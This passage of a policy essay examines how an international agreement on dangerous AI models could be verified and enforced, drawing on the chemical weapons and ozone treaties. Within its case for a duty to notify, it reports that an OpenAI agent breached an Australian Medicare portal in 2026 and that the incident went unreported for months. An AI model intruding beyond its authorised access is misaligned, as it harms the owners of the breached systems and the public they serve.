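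The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how long a restriction should last. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. It opposes making such limits permanent policy. The speed at which open models catch up supports this position, because after some months a restriction mostly keeps a model from people who obey the rules. A drafter can meet much of the objection by giving every restriction an end date, publishing the criteria for access, and letting refused applicants appeal to someone other than the company or government that refused them.

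The essay's complaint about money is harder to address through the wording of a treaty. Repairing software takes staff, and the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps American organisations defend their networks.

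## Checking that states comply

A government that restricts its own AI companies will want evidence that rival governments are restricting theirs. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare what their chemical industries do, and OPCW inspectors visit the plants. Under the Montreal Protocol, which has no inspectors, states report their own production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists measure the levels of those chemicals in the atmosphere to see whether the figures are plausible.

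### What states declare

Every party to the Convention has to declare its relevant chemicals and plants each year under Article VI, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). One declaration covers the past year, and others cover plans for the next. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025* shows that Britain reported its 2024 activities in March 2025, and its 2026 plans in August for Schedule 1 facilities and in September for Schedule 2 and 3 sites. Britain also reports every year on its programme for protection against chemical weapons.

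The OPCW can find some errors in states' declarations without a visit. When a company sells a listed chemical abroad, the exporting and importing states both declare the trade, and the OPCW can compare their figures. The figures often differ, and in 2025 the organisation held workshops in Oman and Mexico on resolving such discrepancies (OPCW, 2026).

A government can declare only what its companies tell it, so it needs laws that oblige them to report. According to the same OPCW document, 131 of the 193 parties have reported laws covering all the initial measures that the treaty requires. Although the treaty has been in force for 29 years, another 36 have reported laws covering only some of these measures, and 26 have either passed none or told the OPCW nothing.

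An AI agreement could require states to declare their large data centres, the chips in them and companies' planned training runs. Sellers and buyers of chips would both report each sale, so that the two reports could be compared. Gaps in national law would matter less, because a few countries host most of the world's AI chips.

### Routine inspections

Inspectors visit a sample of the declared plants to check whether the declarations are true. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 19 at Schedule 3 sites and 169 at other chemical plants. Roughly 5,000 plants were open to inspection, so inspectors would visit each one about once in twenty years on average, though they visit the most dangerous sites far more often. No state has to accept more than 20 inspections a year for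 Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants combined.

These visits have become the core of the OPCW's work. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* notes that, with the declared stockpiles gone, the organisation now concentrates on preventing chemical weapons from re-emerging.

The OPCW starts an inspection by sending the government a form. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the form gives the purpose and type of inspection, the point of entry and the expected time of arrival. Schedule 2 sites get at least 48 hours' notice, and Schedule 3 sites at least 120 hours. Inspectors then walk through the plant, compare its records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They may also take samples.

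Two or five days' notice is tolerable because a chemical plant is hard to disguise. To hide that it had been making a nerve agent, a company would have to clean reactors and pipes, remove waste and rewrite its production records to match its purchases. An AI company could stop a forbidden job and start a permitted one on the same chips within minutes.

### How inspectors avoid learning trade secrets

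Chemical companies worry that inspectors will see their trade secrets. The Convention therefore has an annex on confidential information, which is as binding as the main text, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The Convention also allows "managed access", under which the inspected state may hide things unrelated to chemical weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows an inspected state to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors see only a random selection of buildings. The state may also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid does not violate the convention. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors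 look into a room from the doorway.

The rule on samples is the most useful one for AI. OPCW inspectors can set their instruments to compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and display only the matches. They then learn whether sarin is present but not what the company puts in its new pesticide. Similarly, a data centre could report only whether any job had passed an agreed number of operations.

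The right to log off computers during inspections would seriously undermine checks under an AI agreement, because inspectors would visit a data centre to check the computers themselves, whereas the computers at a chemical plant hold information about the product.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only the sites that a state has declared. For other sites, the Convention lets any party demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere on another party's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

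The annex sets the timetable for a site that the state has not declared:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country | The OPCW tells the state which site they will inspect |
| Within 12 hours of their arrival | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The state accepts the boundary that the accuser drew, or proposes another |
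| Within 36 hours | The state brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| Within 108 hours | The state gives them access to the site |
| Up to 84 hours after that | The inspectors do their work, and can stay longer only if the state agrees |

The longest delay comes from arguing about the boundary. Once the inspectors are there, the two sides may negotiate for up to 72 hours.

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025. When parties have suspected a breach, they have asked for less formal missions instead, for example in Britain, Germany and Ukraine. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used a milder procedure, asking the Council to obtain a clarification from Russia. Russia answered eight days later, according to the OPCW's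 *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). France sent a further letter in May.

States have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the accused state may retaliate with one of its own. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can claim they have cleared it. The accuser may also have to reveal what its spies know to tell the inspectors where to look.

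Preparations for challenge inspections are also incomplete. By the end of May 2025, 51 parties had not told the OPCW which airports or border crossings its inspectors should use, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies would be available to inspectors. The OPCW says it is ready to carry out a challenge inspection, but warns that such gaps could seriously affect how promptly it responds.

The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can tell because the procedure has never been used. An AI agreement could give each party a fixed number of short-notice inspections a year. If inspections happened every year, asking for one would not amount to an accusation. The START I treaty on nuclear arms also had both routine and short-notice inspections (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

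### Five days' warning for a file that takes minutes to copy

Even a challenge inspection that worked perfectly would be far too slow to catch a file. Suppose inspectors want to know whether an undeclared site holds the weights of a forbidden model the size of Mistral Large 4, which takes about 14 minutes to copy over a fast data-centre connection. With the minimum notice and the maximum delay, the state has:

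12 hours + 108 hours = 120 hours, or 7,200 minutes

7,200 ÷ 14 ≈ 514

The state could copy the file more than 500 times, one copy after another, before an inspector entered the building. The timetable is shorter for a declared chemical plant. Inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours of arriving in the country, and the briefing before they enter may take up to three hours. Adding the 12 hours' notice gives the state up to 39 hours, enough time to make 167 copies.

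Erasing the original is even quicker. A disk that writes two gigabytes per second can overwrite the whole file in about nine minutes. An operator that has encrypted the file only needs to destroy every copy of the key, which is a few dozen bytes long.

The rules on leaving the site make this worse. Inspectors may check departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. That is reasonable when they are looking for a tank of nerve agent, but somebody could carry an AI model out on a drive in their pocket. Even bulky objects can be gone before inspectors arrive. In January 2026 OPCW inspectors went to see 75 undeclared gas cylinders near Aleppo, and Syrian officials told them that somebody had removed them a month earlier.

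Even with only one hour between notice and access, the state could still make four copies, so faster inspections would not solve the problem. Inspectors need records that were made before the notice and that the state cannot alter afterwards. START I is a better example here than the Convention because it let each side station inspectors around the clock at certain sites, where they checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a restricted item. A permanent monitor at a data centre would have to check what the computers are doing as well as what passes through the gate.

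### How scientists caught the illegal CFC-11

Parties to the Montreal Protocol report their production, imports and exports of controlled substances to the treaty's secretariat, normally within nine months of the end of the year. Reporting costs little, but a government can leave out a factory that it doesn't know about or wants to hide.

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam and to cool refrigerators. After 2006 the parties to the ozone treaty reported almost no production, and the treaty banned the remaining production in developing countries from 2010. The gas kept leaking from old buildings and appliances, so scientists expected emissions to keep falling slowly. Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China* reports that emissions levelled off in the early 2000s and were rising again by 2013. Leaks from old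 foam can't easily explain that rise.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but only about half as fast as before 2012. The team calculated that emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade.

Remote stations measure air that has already mixed, so they can show that emissions have risen but not exactly where. To find the source, scientists turned to stations closer to industry. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that readings outside Asia fitted a continuing decline in emissions. But at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, the readings jumped whenever polluted air passed over, and the jumps grew larger after 2012.

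The scientists then used weather data to work out where that air had come from, simulating how pollution would have travelled and looking for the pattern of emissions that best fitted the readings. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) found in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* places most of the increase in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

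That accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Scientists could not locate the rest, partly because large regions had no suitable station nearby. The Conversation (2019) called for more stations so that scientists could detect the next violation sooner.

Air measurements traced CFC-11 emissions to eastern China but could not show who was responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* says that new production was the likely cause, but that the study could not identify the industry. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* says that the agency, a campaign group, had investigated on the ground and found widespread illegal use of the gas among Chinese foam makers in 2018.

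Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal factories, and the treaty's parties asked their expert panels to investigate the emissions. The response seems to have worked, since measurements published in 2021 showed that by 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to about their level before the rise and global emissions had fallen sharply.

The episode took about seven years, most of them before anyone outside the illegal trade knew there was a problem. Matthew Rigby said in 2019 that the extra emissions had not undone the ozone layer's recent recovery, though they could postpone a full recovery if they continued. But a check that took seven years would be useless for cyber-capable models, because developers of open models tend to match the leaders within a year.

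### What could do these jobs for AI

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement focus on chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) list eleven possible mechanisms, mostly from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They want a system that could halt very large training runs, and one of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. They do not claim that the system is ready, and they specifically say that mechanisms requiring modified hardware are not.

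| Method | Nearest counterpart in the two treaties | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Declarations of chemicals and trade | Companies' sales records and some governments' export licences, but no international register |
| Inspection of data centres | Routine inspections | Commercial security audits, but no treaty that admits foreign inspectors |
| Logs of training runs | A plant's production records | Logs that companies keep for themselves; outside checking is still a design |
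| Chips that report on their own use | Sample analysis that shows only matches | Chips that can prove their identity and software; proof of the training they did is still a design |

**A register of chips** would give each chip a serial number and record every change of owner, from the factory to the data centre. It would require no new technology, and most of the records would start with one manufacturer, TSMC. But the register would be hard to keep accurate, because many chips were sold before any register existed, smugglers won't report their sales, and an owner can claim that a missing chip broke.

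A register could also include remote location checks. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The check can reveal that a chip has moved from Texas to Shanghai, but not what the chip is doing.

Inspectors in a data centre could count the chips, read their serial numbers and see how the servers are connected. The connections matter because training a large model requires fast links between thousands of chips. But inspectors couldn't tell what the chips had been computing by looking at them.

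To check compliance, inspectors would need logs of the training runs. Developers already record what their chips do so they can find faults and plan costs, but a dishonest developer could edit the record. A well-known way to make this harder is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry alters every hash after it. If inspectors hold a copy of the latest hash, the developer can't secretly rewrite the log.

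The developer could still have written false log entries from the start. A monitor could check for this using the copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. It would choose two consecutive copies at random and repeat the training between them, starting from the first. If the log is accurate, the result should closely match the second copy. The monitor would need access to the weights and training data, which developers most want to protect, so it would have to work on equipment that both parties trust. Nobody has shown that such an arrangement would satisfy two hostile governments.

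**Hardware attestation** lets a chip prove what it has done. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses the key to sign statements that others can check. Some AI chips already do this to prove to cloud customers that they are genuine and run approved software. For a treaty, they would also have to count the operations used for each job and sign the total. They would then have to resist tampering by an owner with a state's money and laboratories, which is much more than ordinary customers require.

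Al Ramiah and colleagues go further and describe chips that would enforce a limit. In one design, a chip stops working unless its owner regularly renews its licence. Another allows fast connections only within a small, fixed group of chips, so nobody could join thousands together for one run. Chips already sold lack these features, and a state would hesitate to fill its data centres with chips that somebody else could switch off.

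### Finding a training run is easier than finding a file

All four methods work better on training than on possession, mainly because training a leading model is a large industrial project. The 32,000 H200 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would draw about 40 megawatts, excluding cooling, or as much as about 30,000 American homes. Such a site needs power lines, cooling equipment and a lot of construction, which satellites can see. One server with a finished model draws a four-thousandth as much power and could fit in any office basement.

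Size also helps inspectors who check only a sample. Suppose a company declares 200,000 chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them, or 16 per cent, for a forbidden run. Inspectors choose 20 chips at random, and each chip can prove which job it has worked on. The chance that they miss the secret run is the chance that all 20 come from the other 84 per cent:

0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.03

The inspectors have a 97 per cent chance of catching it. If the company instead secretly trains the invented model Lockpick on 480 of the 200,000 chips, the same sample has only a 5 per cent chance of including one of them. The inspectors would have to check about 1,250 chips to raise that to 95 per cent. The calculation also assumes chips that can provide proof of what they have run, and these don't exist yet.

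A company might split a training run among several firms or countries so that no single site stands out. Inspectors would then have to add up the parts, which they could do only if all the states involved took part. Hidden data centres are harder to check, because inspectors can't take samples from undeclared chips.

Large runs can also finish quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two limits that often appear in proposals: 10²⁰ operations per second for a group of connected chips and 10²⁵ operations for a single training run. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, a group at the first limit would reach the second in:

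10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹ per second) = 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours

On the Convention's timetable for challenge inspections, inspectors could arrive two days after the model was finished. Monitoring therefore has to be continuous, or start from plans that developers declare in advance.

Inspectors have much less evidence to look for once a model is finished, because it needs no further training and a new copy has no past activity to trace. An agreement that limits training has a reasonable chance of being verifiable, while detecting violations of a ban on possessing certain weights would depend mostly on informers, spies and luck.

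The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, doubts that even the first kind can work. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon that inspectors can count and cap, and that the contest is industrial, over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a fair objection to treating each model like a missile. But the Montreal Protocol controlled an industry by counting what it made, and chips are at least as easy to count as tonnes of gas. The harder problem is that the amount of computing is a less reliable guide each year to what a model can do.

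### Why nothing corresponds to measuring the air

Scientists could catch the CFC-11 producers in China because the gas drifted out of the country, and they could measure it from South Korea and Japan without asking China for permission. CFC-11 is also the same substance wherever it turns up, and emitting more of it raises the readings. An AI model has none of these properties. Someone can copy or run it on a private machine without sending anything outside the building, and any traffic that does leave is usually encrypted.

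The harm does reach other countries. Companies see the attacks on their networks, and security researchers record attacks on decoy computers. The researchers can sometimes recognise an AI system by its speed or by how it reacts to text planted for it. But a victim who learns that an AI model carried out the attack may still not know which model it was, who trained it or where it ran. And no one can use the attacks to calculate how many copies of a model exist, as scientists calculate global emissions.

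Satellites are the closest substitute. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to track the construction of the largest data centres. This lets outsiders check how much computing a country can do, but not what it uses that computing for.

Informers are the other substitute. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which breached a treaty that had no inspections. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. A large training run involves many engineers, so an agreement could protect and reward those who report a violation. This would work better in some countries than in others, and no one can predict when an informer will come forward.

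### Daley's warning that better checks reveal more secrets

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, thinks that even if all the missing technology existed, it could make an agreement harder to reach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China would tell each other in advance about any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Both could continue training and would give up only the chance to surprise each other.

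To confirm that a run stayed within the rules, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. A rival that saw the answers would learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve the military. Even a series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store them until it had better AI to analyse them.

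Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand closer checks, which makes the fear of spying worse. Better monitoring technology can speed up the loop, because the tools that detect cheating also extract more secrets.

His historical example is the negotiation on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no scientific finding supported either number. Each reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspections.

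Concerns about secrecy can lead states to reject verification. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the biological weapons ban because of concerns about proprietary information. An American official negotiating AI controls would find it even harder to let Chinese monitors into a data centre that also works for US intelligence.

The best reply is that negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention stopped the same loop by settling in advance what inspectors could see, how long they could stay and what they could learn from a sample. The OPCW has since carried out thousands of inspections in an industry full of trade secrets, and no state has left the treaty. A monitor who learns only whether a run passed the limit learns much less than Daley's long list of questions suggests. Rival governments can already see the data centres from space, so declaring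 that a site exists reveals little.

The reply addresses trade secrets well but certainty less well. The parties stopped asking for closer checks partly because they accepted some doubt. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. The Novichok attack in Salisbury happened less than six months later. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Inspectors had checked what Russia declared, but the procedure for checking anything undeclared had never been used. A reporting system on chips would also produce far more data than a visit every few years, so the worry about accumulating clues is more serious for AI.

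Daley accepts part of the reply. He wants monitoring systems that separate the answer about compliance from everything else and show the inspected state what they collected. He points to recent experiments that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but says nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. He also proposes that the two countries test the methods together before their positions become fixed, and publish how much cheating each method would miss. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for the later ban on all nuclear tests.

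How much doubt the parties can tolerate depends on the agreement's purpose. Under the bargain that Daley describes, if a training run goes undetected, the other side loses some warning. If the agreement bans dangerous models altogether, one undetected run can produce a file that anyone could copy, so the parties would want far more certainty and would have to expose more secrets to get it. The first agreement between rivals is therefore more likely to require notice of large training runs than to forbid them.

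## Responding to violations and leaks

A party that breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention can lose some of its rights in the OPCW, while one that breaks the Montreal Protocol usually gets a timetable for returning to compliance and help in meeting it. Both approaches depend on the offender being able to correct the violation by destroying its weapons or closing its factories. If an AI model's files leak, the offender cannot destroy the copies that others have made, so an agreement on AI models needs other remedies as well.

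### Penalties under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out its response to violations in four short paragraphs, titled *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*. The Executive Council first asks a party to correct a problem by a set date. If the party fails, the conference of all the parties may suspend that party's rights. For violations that could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the conference may recommend collective measures, such as sanctions. It must also bring the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Wasil and colleagues point out that relying on an outside body for enforcement can lead to deadlock. Any of five states can veto a Security Council decision.

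### Syria from 2013 to 2026

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Convention on 14 September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The last of these chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *100% of declared chemical weapons materials destroyed or removed from Syria* (2014). That August, OPCW (2014) announced that specialists on the US ship Cape Ray had neutralised the 600 most dangerous tonnes at sea, including 581 tonnes of a sarin precursor.

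This was a remarkable achievement in the middle of a civil war, but the government had hidden part of its programme and kept using chemical weapons. In April 2014, while ships were still removing the declared chemicals, a Syrian military helicopter released a toxic chemical over the town of Talmenes.

Identifying who was responsible for the chemical attacks in Syria took longer than removing the country's stockpile. In August 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW team to do so. The team blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State group for others. In October 2017 it also blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. The next month Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, according to the disarmament blog The Trench.

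The parties then bypassed the Security Council. Sixty-five of them called a special conference in June 2018, which told the OPCW to set up its own team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2020 that team reported that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. Markers in the sarin matched what Syria had declared about its own chemical programme.

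In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had and the sites behind the Ltamenah attacks, and to explain the gaps in its original declaration. According to OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syria did none of this. On 21 April 2021 the conference took away its rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office. Quinn and Masterson's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (2021) reports a vote of 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia and China voted against.

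Syria was the first member whose rights the OPCW suspended. The penalty came four years after the Ltamenah attacks, and the Syrian government could easily do without its vote in the organization. Military force had not worked much better. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, but Syrian forces used chlorine again in 2018.

Syria began to cooperate fully only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once it had completed every measure the Council had requested. As of April 2026 it had completed none of them, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Nineteen of 26 questions about its declaration remained open, and the OPCW suspected more than 100 sites beyond the 26 that Assad's government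 had declared.

But Syria's new government was opening sites and handing over documents, and the parties didn't want to punish it for its predecessor's crimes. They had already relaxed the condition in November 2025, when OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Council restore the rights in view of "any progress made". In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and in June Syria corrected its declaration. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

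In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. By October Syria had 18 suspects in custody, its foreign minister said in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

Syria's new government could hand over bombs and papers because they were still where Assad's officials had left them. If a government had secretly trained a dangerous AI model and passed it to its allies, an honest successor could delete its own copy but could not recover the allies' copies. Acting early would therefore matter much more for an AI agreement than for the chemical weapons treaty. An AI agreement would also need a heavier penalty than the loss of voting rights, such as losing access to other parties' best models for defence.

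### Accusations against a stronger state

Russia has faced less scrutiny than Syria did. After the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but the organisation did not say who had used it. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats, which they could have done without any treaty. Two years later another Novichok agent poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Quinn and Masterson report that 58 states condemned the attack, but Russia kept its vote at the OPCW.

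In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW called the evidence it had at the time "insufficiently substantiated". The OPCW later found that samples from the front contained CS, a riot control agent that the Convention bans as a method of warfare, but it again did not name the user. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council, but only because too few parties voted to re-elect it.

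The OPCW's staff can't start an investigation themselves, as its head told the Council in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). They also have no general power to name culprits. The 2018 decision gave them that power only for Syria, and a wider mandate was "out of the question" at the time, according to the *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). For any other country, the parties have to decide case by case, although the staff may help a state with its own investigation if asked.

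The United States or China would probably be accused of violating an AI agreement at some point, and each has a veto on the Security Council and many allies in any conference. The drafters should therefore write the power to investigate into the treaty itself, since they are unlikely to get it once a powerful state is the suspect. The two governments might refuse to sign such a treaty, but they might accept a weaker version that lets investigators establish the facts of any serious incident and leaves the response to the parties.

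Even then, the accused would attack the investigators. In September 2026, nearly two years after Assad fell, Russia's UN ambassador was still accusing the OPCW of politicising its work on Syria, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The OPCW's team had staff from all five of its regional groups and sent evidence to several independent laboratories. These precautions didn't persuade Russia, but they may have helped persuade some of the 87 states that voted for the suspension.

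### Help before penalties

The Montreal Protocol treats most violations as a lack of capacity to comply. A party can report another party or report that it cannot comply itself despite its best efforts, and the treaty's secretariat can raise a case when the figures look wrong. The case goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, two from each region, which looks for what the procedure calls an "amicable solution". The committee usually works out a timetable for compliance with the government concerned and recommends it to the annual meeting of all the parties.

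The meeting can choose from a list of measures that the parties agreed in 1992. The first is assistance, such as money, equipment, training or help with collecting data. The meeting can also issue a caution or suspend rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in the controlled chemicals.

Russia's case tested the procedure in the 1990s. As a developed country, Russia had to stop making CFCs by 1 January 1996, but its economy had collapsed along with the Soviet Union. In May 1995 its government told the other parties that it could not meet the deadline and wanted several more years. The committee treated this as Russia reporting its own non-compliance.

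In December 1995 the parties recommended international funding for Russia, on condition that it regularly reported its progress. They also restricted its exports of the gases to other former Soviet republics, so that Russia could not profit from the delay by supplying countries that had closed their own factories. Russia objected strongly to the restriction but stayed in the treaty and negotiated. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, paid for much of the conversion of Russian industry. The World Bank and a group of donor governments later paid the factories to stop production, which ended in December 2000.

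Russia was almost five years late in ending CFC production, and smugglers sold some of its CFCs in the West in the meantime. But the other parties got the factories closed without driving Russia out of the treaty. Punishment alone would not have given a bankrupt industry the means to change, and it would have given other governments a good reason to hide their own problems.

An AI agreement could use the same procedure for a party that has signed in good faith but can't inspect its data centres or protect its companies' weights from foreign spies. The other parties could send specialists and pay for better security, and meanwhile bar companies from keeping the weights of listed models in that country, much as the ozone treaty's parties restricted Russia's exports. The procedure would do little against a government that secretly trains a model for its own hackers, because that government doesn't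 lack money or skill. A five-year delay would also be far too long for AI models.

### What remains after a leak

Someone who steals a model's weights may keep them secret or publish them. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep them secret, so that the victim doesn't start looking for the thief. While the weights remain secret, the other parties may still be able to prevent wider circulation. Once the weights are on the internet, the parties can only slow their use and reduce the damage.

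Deleting copies of a leaked model doesn't achieve much. Meta sent takedown requests after somebody posted the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, but people kept sharing the weights. If a thousand people download a file and the authorities delete 99 per cent of the copies, ten remain, and anyone who has one can replace the rest within a day.

**Warning and patching** do more good, because defenders can fix many of the flaws before attackers use the model to find them. Suppose a developer notices on 8 March that a thief has copied the weights of a closed model, and the thief publishes them on 26 April. If the developer warns other governments immediately instead of waiting until the weights are public, they have seven weeks to prepare. At the rate Mozilla fixed flaws in Firefox in April 2026, that is enough time for nearly 700 fixes, though few organisations have Mozilla's staff.

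A warning that a model has been stolen needs to come with access to the model, so that defenders can look for the same flaws as the thief. An agreement could require the developer to provide this access, through a service for vetted emergency response teams in every party's territory, within days of a theft. The first warning should be confidential, because criminals who saw a public one would learn that the weights are worth looking for. Once the weights are public, the warning should be too, because secrecy would then only hurt defenders who haven't heard about the leak.

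**Cutting off hosting and compute** makes a leaked model harder to use on a large scale. Governments need contacts at websites and cloud companies, and the legal authority to give them orders, before a leak happens, because passing a law afterwards would delay the response by months.

**Penalties for whoever released the model** might deter the next leak, though they can't undo the damage. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make the treaty's prohibitions part of its criminal law and to apply that law to its citizens abroad. A similar clause in an AI treaty would make it harder for a thief to escape prosecution by working from another country. It would not apply to a developer that had published its model legally, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, before the parties put that model on a list.

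Punishing developers is harder. A company that ignored the agreed security rules deserves a penalty, but one that followed them and still had its model weights stolen by a foreign intelligence service is a victim. If both face the same fine for a leak, both have a reason to hide it. Hiding a leak should therefore carry a much heavier penalty than having one.

### A duty to notify

In 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government didn't hear about it for months. Until a government knows about a breach, it can't fix the vulnerability, check whether the intruder took anything or look for the same weakness in its other systems. Evidence also disappears during the delay, because many organisations delete old access records to save space.

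An agreement that covered only leaks and forbidden models might not have required the company to tell Australia anything, because nobody had stolen or published a model's weights and no state had ordered an attack. The duty to notify should therefore cover any serious intrusion by a company's AI system, even an accidental one, and the warning should go to both the company's own government and the country where the damage occurred.

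Nuclear safety offers a good precedent for a treaty on notification. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station had detected the radiation two days later. That September, states adopted a convention on early notification, which entered into force in October. It requires a state to report an accident "forthwith" if the radiation could cross a border and matter to another country's safety. Negotiators could agree quickly because the treaty didn't limit anyone's nuclear programme and every government could imagine being downwind. Both reasons would apply to an AI treaty that dealt only with notification.

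A requirement to report "forthwith" is too vague, because a company that wants more time could interpret it loosely. European Union rules on cybersecurity require operators of important services to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a month. A company can send the early warning without knowing the cause. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, which is too slow because weights can be copied in minutes.

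Someone also has to receive the warning and know what to do with it. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that even the US government and American AI companies have no standard way to exchange information about threats. She calls their dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along. She also notes that the government's information about hostile users often stays classified, so the companies never see it. The problem is worse between governments. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would not have helped Australia.

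A government may also hesitate to pass on a warning that embarrasses one of its leading companies or reveals a weakness in its own networks. The way the Montreal Protocol's parties treated Russia suggests a partial solution. A party that reports its own incident on time could get help and a lighter response, while the others could presume the worst explanation for an incident that a party concealed. That presumption would work only if concealed incidents had a fair chance of being discovered, so victims, employees and security researchers also need a way to report them.

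### Proving who was behind an attack

The OPCW's fifth report on responsibility for attacks in Syria shows how much work it can take to support an accusation. OPCW (2026) concluded that a helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people whom the investigators could name and dozens of others. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples, and examined whether somebody could have staged the scene. It published its findings more than nine years after the attack.

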